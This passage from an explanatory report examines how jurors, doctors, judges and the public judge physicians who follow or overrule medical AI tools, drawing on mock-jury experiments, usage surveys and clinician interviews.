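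- following the tool: 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%
- overruling the tool: 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%

He should overrule it, even though jurors would judge him more harshly if something went wrong.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

In every version of Ella's case the doctor works with AI, so the case cannot show whether a hospital that installs such a tool raises or lowers its doctors' legal risk. A series of experiments about radiologists, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, includes a comparison with doctors who work without AI.

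Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged cases where a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Depending on the version, the radiologist worked alone, used an AI that also missed the problem, or used an AI that found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI makes errors.

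*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports another study, in which 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a blood thinner, which led to permanent brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the other half read that he had interpreted it both before and after seeing the result.

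| Version of the brain-bleed case | Study | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2025 | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 2025 | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | 2025 | about 33% |
| AI found it | 2025 | nearly 75% |
| AI found it, one reading after the AI's result | 2026 | 75% |
| AI found it, one reading before and one after | 2026 | 53% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look much worse than having no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong helped little, and the difference (50%, against 56% without AI) is small enough to be chance in groups of this size. Disagreement with an AI therefore seems to hurt the doctor more than agreement helps. A plausible reason is that the AI's finding shows the bleed was detectable. A second radiologist who spotted it might hurt the doctor just as much, but the versions that Brown University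 describes do not include one.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, the error rate jurors heard was the **false omission rate**, the share of scans the AI clears that contain a problem. If a tool clears 1,000 scans and 10 of them contain a bleed, its false omission rate is 1%. Knowing the rate lowered the share of jurors who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein explains this by saying that people assume AI is almost magical, and that learning about its mistakes makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. That explanation fits cases where the radiologist overrules the AI better than it fits this one, where the two agreed and doubts about the AI should have made its agreement a weaker excuse. Perhaps jurors reasoned that a bleed missed by a tool that seldom misses them must have been hard to see. In that case, information about the AI's quality helped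 the doctor by making the AI's agreement stronger evidence in the doctor's favor.

Reading the scan twice lowered the share of participants siding with the patient from 106 of 142 to 74 of 140, a drop of 22 percentage points, though the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 11 to 33. The lower share is roughly the same as in the version without AI, although the two figures come from separate studies. The result resembles the finding that patients trust a doctor more if the AI suggests a diagnosis only after the doctor has made an assessment.

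The careful radiologist both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so it is unclear which of these jurors valued. Separating them would require a version in which both readings come after the AI's result. The AI was also right in both versions, so the study does not show whether double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

Double reading takes longer, and Bernstein told the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) that radiology practices face a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability. Single reading also has drawbacks. Grayson Baird, a co-author, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong reasons never to disagree with an AI, because a lawyer will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. Patients then undergo extra scans and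 tests that the radiologist thought unnecessary, and everyone pays for them. A quicker safeguard may be for doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, as *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends. None of these experiments tested whether a written reason would persuade a jury as well as a second look does.

### No figure for how many doctors use the AI

Jurors in these AI studies do not appear to learn what share of doctors use the tool or follow its advice. Ella's hospital uses Oncology-AI routinely, but a juror could assume either that most oncologists work this way or that the hospital is unusual. In the brain-bleed case, jurors learn how one radiologist worked.

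Tobia and colleagues asked participants whether most physicians would have made the same decision. Participants judged a decision that agreed with the tool to be more common, just as they judged it more reasonable. They had been told nothing about other doctors, so they must have inferred what was common from the story. They may have assumed that other doctors would make the decision because it seemed sensible, which is the reverse of using custom as evidence of good practice.

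The researchers predict that as AI becomes more common, jurors will more strongly favour doctors who accept its advice. The lawsuits about companies and the theory that unusual actions look more like causes both support this prediction. The same trend would put doctors who overrule the tool at greater risk. If nine in ten oncologists followed Oncology-AI, one who ignored it would be like the trucking company that skipped a precaution nearly everyone else took.

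The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Jurors judging a company heard the percentage as an established fact, but the experts in a malpractice trial would probably dispute it. An oncologist's decision about whether a recommendation suits a particular patient also differs from the trucking company's decision about whether to buy a known safety feature.

### Online jurors and real trials

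Price, Gerke and Cohen welcomed the 2020 experiment on their hypothetical case but gave several reasons why its results might not predict what happens in court. Very few malpractice claims reach a jury, because most settle and a judge can end a case if no reasonable juror could find for the patient. Their example is a doctor who rejects the tool's unorthodox advice and gives standard care. Mock jurors rated this the second least reasonable of the four decisions, but if the standard of care was clear, a judge would probably rule for the doctor before the case reached a jury.

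Jurors who do hear a case receive instructions from the judge, listen to experts from both sides and then deliberate. Price, Gerke and Cohen point out that individual opinions are not a reliable guide to a group's verdict. Deliberation could widen the difference between scenarios. If 75% of people side with the patient, as in the brain-bleed case with one reading, a randomly drawn jury of twelve would begin with a majority for the patient about 94% of the time. If 53% do, as with two readings, it would do so about 47% of the time. If the initial majority usually prevails, a gap of 22 points between individuals would become a gap of about 47 points between juries. Discussion might also narrow the gap, for example if one juror explained to the others that AI tools make mistakes.

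The researchers reply that mock jurors' views matter even if no jury hears the case, because lawyers decide what to offer or accept in a settlement by estimating what a jury would do. Price, Gerke and Cohen agree that settlements depend on such estimates. Tacconelli and colleagues add that there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Penn State notes that most malpractice claims settle out of public view and that cases reaching court take years.

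This is a good defence of using invented cases, but it does not address the point about experts. Tobia and colleagues suggest that future experiments could include opposing experts, to test whether laypeople tend to side with the expert who favours the AI. The absence of experts is especially important for the question of custom, because in a real malpractice trial expert witnesses tell the jury what most doctors do.

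## Surveys and interviews on how AI is used and regarded

If Ella's case reached a jury, an expert witness could cite many figures on how many doctors use AI, but far fewer on how many follow its advice. There are even fewer on how accurately doctors and jurors guess either number.

### How many doctors use AI, and for what

The executive summary of the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) puts the share of doctors who use AI at work at over 80%. That is too high. The 81% behind it includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who reported using at least one was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 American doctors in January and early February, and 1,342 of them answered this question. These were their most common uses:

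| Doctors who use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

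Most of doctors' AI use is reading and paperwork. An expert who told the jury that 72% of doctors use AI would be correct, but jurors might imagine 72% of doctors taking treatment advice from it, as Dr. Jones did.

Paperwork is also hard to separate from medical advice, since a doctor who asks an AI to summarise the research on a drug may get a recommended dosage. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, of the records of OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians put medical questions to an AI. The platform's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, 33.1% of physicians' queries concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The average user sent 39.5 queries a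 month, which at those rates would be about 13 on treatment and five or six on diagnosis. Oncologists and haematologists used the platform most.

Such records avoid the errors in people's reports of their own habits, but they show only what clinicians asked. An oncologist who looked up a dosage and rejected it counts the same as one who prescribed it. The study also covers only one product, whose maker supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors.

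A poll of 650 Russian doctors comes closer to measuring reliance. Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе* ("75% of doctors in Russia use AI at work") reports that 59% had changed a decision at least once after consulting an AI. Two thirds used it to check their own judgment, and only 3% called its role decisive. Half said that about one answer in three or four needed substantial correction. Because the 59% includes doctors who changed only one decision, the poll does not show how often doctors follow the advice.

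Other surveys give quite different numbers. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on two polls by the West Health-Gallup Center. In the poll of 1,007 American clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, and 53% of primary care doctors had used it to review test results or images. That is three times the medical association's 17% for help with diagnosis. The association surveyed all specialties and asked which uses doctors "incorporate" into their practice, which probably excludes someone who tried a tool once. Two honest experts could therefore give a jury different figures, 17% or 53%, for the share of doctors who do something like what Dr. Jones did.

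The figures also go out of date quickly. *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that the share of physicians using AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. The survey was done for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells software to clinicians. Cases take years to reach court, so jurors who judged Dr. Jones by what doctors do at the time of trial could hold him to a custom that did not exist when he treated Ella.

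### Judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of 502 American federal judges from a population of 1,738. About 60% of the 112 who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) adds that judges and their staff used it mostly for legal research.

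The random sample protects against bias in whom the researchers invited, but judges who use AI may still have been more likely to reply. If those who did not reply used it at half the rate of those who did, the figure for the whole sample would be about 37% instead of 60%.

Judges also disagree about whether their chambers should use AI. A third of respondents permit or encourage it, 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Most respondents have tried using AI for research, but a judge who does so cannot assume that most colleagues approve.

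### Do people know how common AI use is?

CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 46% of Americans do not know whether anyone has ever used AI in their care. Their beliefs about doctors' use of AI in general must therefore come from something other than their own care, perhaps from the news or from how often they use AI themselves.

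People may misjudge even their own use of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 Americans four short tasks each, with an optional chatbot below the answer box. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI.

| Tasks | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 47% |
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
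| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |

The easier tasks included adding 27 and 56. Even the harder ones, such as naming five Olympic medallists, took under five minutes. The gap was smaller for the harder tasks, so there is no reason to expect a 14-point gap when a doctor chooses a dosage.

The gap may not reflect a mistaken belief either. People who would prefer to do a sum themselves can still know that they will use a chatbot if one is in front of them. Yu and colleagues also counted anyone who typed even one prompt as having used AI, including people who were just checking an answer or were curious. Because the two groups were mostly different people, the study cannot show whether any individual misjudged their own behaviour.

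Participants in a further study also overestimated how much AI helped, expecting it to save 55.7 seconds per task when it saved 7.5. In this setting, people underestimated how often AI was used and overestimated its quality.

Participants predicted their own use, whereas Ella's family would have to estimate other people's. Nobody seems to have asked doctors how many of their colleagues follow AI advice and then checked the answers. Players in Mutzner and colleagues' group game estimated one another's contributions almost exactly, but they had just played ten rounds together, whereas a doctor seldom sees what a colleague does with an AI recommendation.

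The West Health-Gallup polls compare doctors' guesses about patients with patients' own answers, although about approval of AI, not frequency of use. Among 5,330 patients, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could override. Only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be. The 20-point gap that Thompson reports does not measure how far off doctors were, because 56% is a share of patients and 36% is a share of doctors. If every doctor's patients were like those polled, most of each doctor's patients would be comfortable, and 64% of doctors would have failed to recognise this. But a doctor who guessed 45% would be only 11 points too low. Many doctors seem to underestimate their patients' acceptance of AI, but the polls do not show by how much.

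### Which uses of AI people find acceptable

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Each participant rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each average comes from about 70 people. Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use. These are some of the uses with the most at stake, with drug discovery for comparison:

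| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Benefits someone | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% | 27% | 51% | 68% |
| Medical advice without a health professional | 2.98 | 88% | 23% | 2% | 23% | 27% |
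| Following advice too complex for any human to understand | 3.06 | 77% | 21% | 9% | 27% | 33% |
| Decisions about one's own medical treatment | 3.73 | 77% | 35% | 4% | 26% | 24% |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 11% | 38% | 46% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |

The five qualities predicted the ratings very well. For uses by organisations, the equation was:

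acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality is measured by the share of people who ticked it. For criminal sentences, the predicted rating is 5.92 − 1.49 + 0.21 − 0.89 − 1.31 − 0.61 = 1.83, and the actual rating was 1.85. Across all 100 uses, the five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

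The weight for benefit in this equation could be due to chance, although benefit had the largest weight for uses in people's private lives. If people judge hospitals as they judge other organisations, they could still find an AI that helps patients unacceptable because it seems unnatural or leaves nobody accountable. However, "benefits someone" is a much looser idea than accurate advice, and the researchers did not ask about accuracy.

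The equation probably fits well partly because people tick "risky" or "unnatural" for anything they dislike. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by averaging the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight. The qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, about half as much as before.

The low score for medical advice concerns people who consult no professional, so it has little bearing on Dr. Jones's case. A doctor's involvement makes a large difference. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 3% were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own and another 47% were open to it if a human did a final review. But 41% were not open to it at all, and a family in that group might object to Dr. Jones's reliance on Oncology-AI no matter how carefully he checked the dosage.

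One item is close to a defence Dr. Jones might offer. Participants gave a rating of 2.08 to justifying a personal decision by citing AI advice, such as ending a relationship because an AI recommended it, and 81% said this reduces accountability, the highest share for any use. If people feel the same way about doctors who cite AI advice, telling Ella's family "the tool recommended it" could make them angrier.

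Evidence about accuracy may not persuade people who object to AI on principle. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build AI for ten purposes, including acting as a lawyer and giving medical advice, and asked for their reasons. People who said no appealed to a rule, such as that some work needs a human being, more often than people who said yes.

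### Does familiarity make AI more acceptable?

The uses that Eriksson and colleagues' participants had most experience of also tended to be the most acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. Individuals with more experience also tended to be more accepting, though this link was weaker. People could be coming to accept what they are used to, which would help Dr. Jones as tools like his spread, but they could equally be trying only what they already accept. The second explanation is weaker for uses that an employer or a public agency imposes, because people don't choose them, and the link held there too, with a typical correlation of 0.21. But people who like technology may both notice such uses more and approve of them more.

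A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants also reported their experience, then ticked the qualities, then rated acceptability, so some may have adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones.

The medical association's repeated surveys have a similar problem. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of doctors using AI rose from 38% to 72%, and the share who thought it gave them an advantage in caring for patients rose from 65% to 76%. Use may have improved doctors' opinions, good opinions may have encouraged use, or better tools may have increased both.

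In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people randomly assigned to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% among people assigned to work alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Using AI therefore made people more likely to choose it again and improved their opinion of its speed, at least within a single session. The experiment did not test whether using AI also made people think that doing so was right.

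Eriksson and colleagues asked something close to the question that matters for Ella's jury. Participants reported their own experience and also rated whether "most people" or "organizations" in their country do each thing. The main results concern participants' own experience, so they do not show whether a use that merely seems common also seems more acceptable.

### Doctors who used a chest X-ray tool

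Interviews can bring out reasons that questionnaires miss. For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, ten individually and ten in two groups. The clinic had introduced an AI system that labels each chest X-ray normal or abnormal. Doctors could act immediately on X-rays labelled normal, which a radiologist checked by the next day. The radiologist reported on those labelled abnormal the same day.

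Several doctors said that colleagues affected their view of the tool. One described a "herd effect" and thought she might avoid the tool if many others did. Another said he would find it more credible and use it more if the rest of his team found it useful. He was relying on his colleagues' judgment of its quality, whereas she might have followed them whatever their reasons. Stories about the tool also spread, such as one in which it spotted a collapsed lung in a patient who then got care.

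The doctor who thought a widely used, highly regarded tool could protect him legally added that one still under trial would not help in a defence. But a colleague said that wide use "doesn't necessarily mean that it's correct", and that she would be the one who had to call the patient back if the plan proved wrong.

Many of the doctors thought that the tool flagged too many X-rays, and this view had some basis, since the tool had wrongly flagged about 28% of normal ones in an earlier test. They were willing to use it partly because a radiologist would eventually look at every image. One said it would be unfair for the family doctor to bear all the responsibility. Oncology-AI has no such check in Ella's story, so Dr. Jones's colleagues might be less comfortable with it even if it were just as accurate.

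The researchers interviewed only doctors who had used the tool at least once. This excluded any doctors who had never tried it because their colleagues lacked interest, and they would be the clearest examples of peer influence. The interviewer was a family physician and a member of the research team ran the programme, so participants may have softened their criticism.

Doctors may also be wrong about what influences them. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% said that validation of a tool's safety and effectiveness by a trusted body was important in deciding whether to adopt it, but only 44% said the same of its use by other physicians they know. In the maze experiment, however, news of common use had the larger effect. Doctors may really care less about what others do than people solving mazes do, or they may not notice its effect on them, or prefer not to admit it.

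To find out, researchers could tell a random half of the doctors at many clinics how many of their colleagues act on the tool's results before the radiologist reports, then compare how often each half does so. One clinic would have too few doctors, since only 31 at the clinic studied were eligible even for the interviews.
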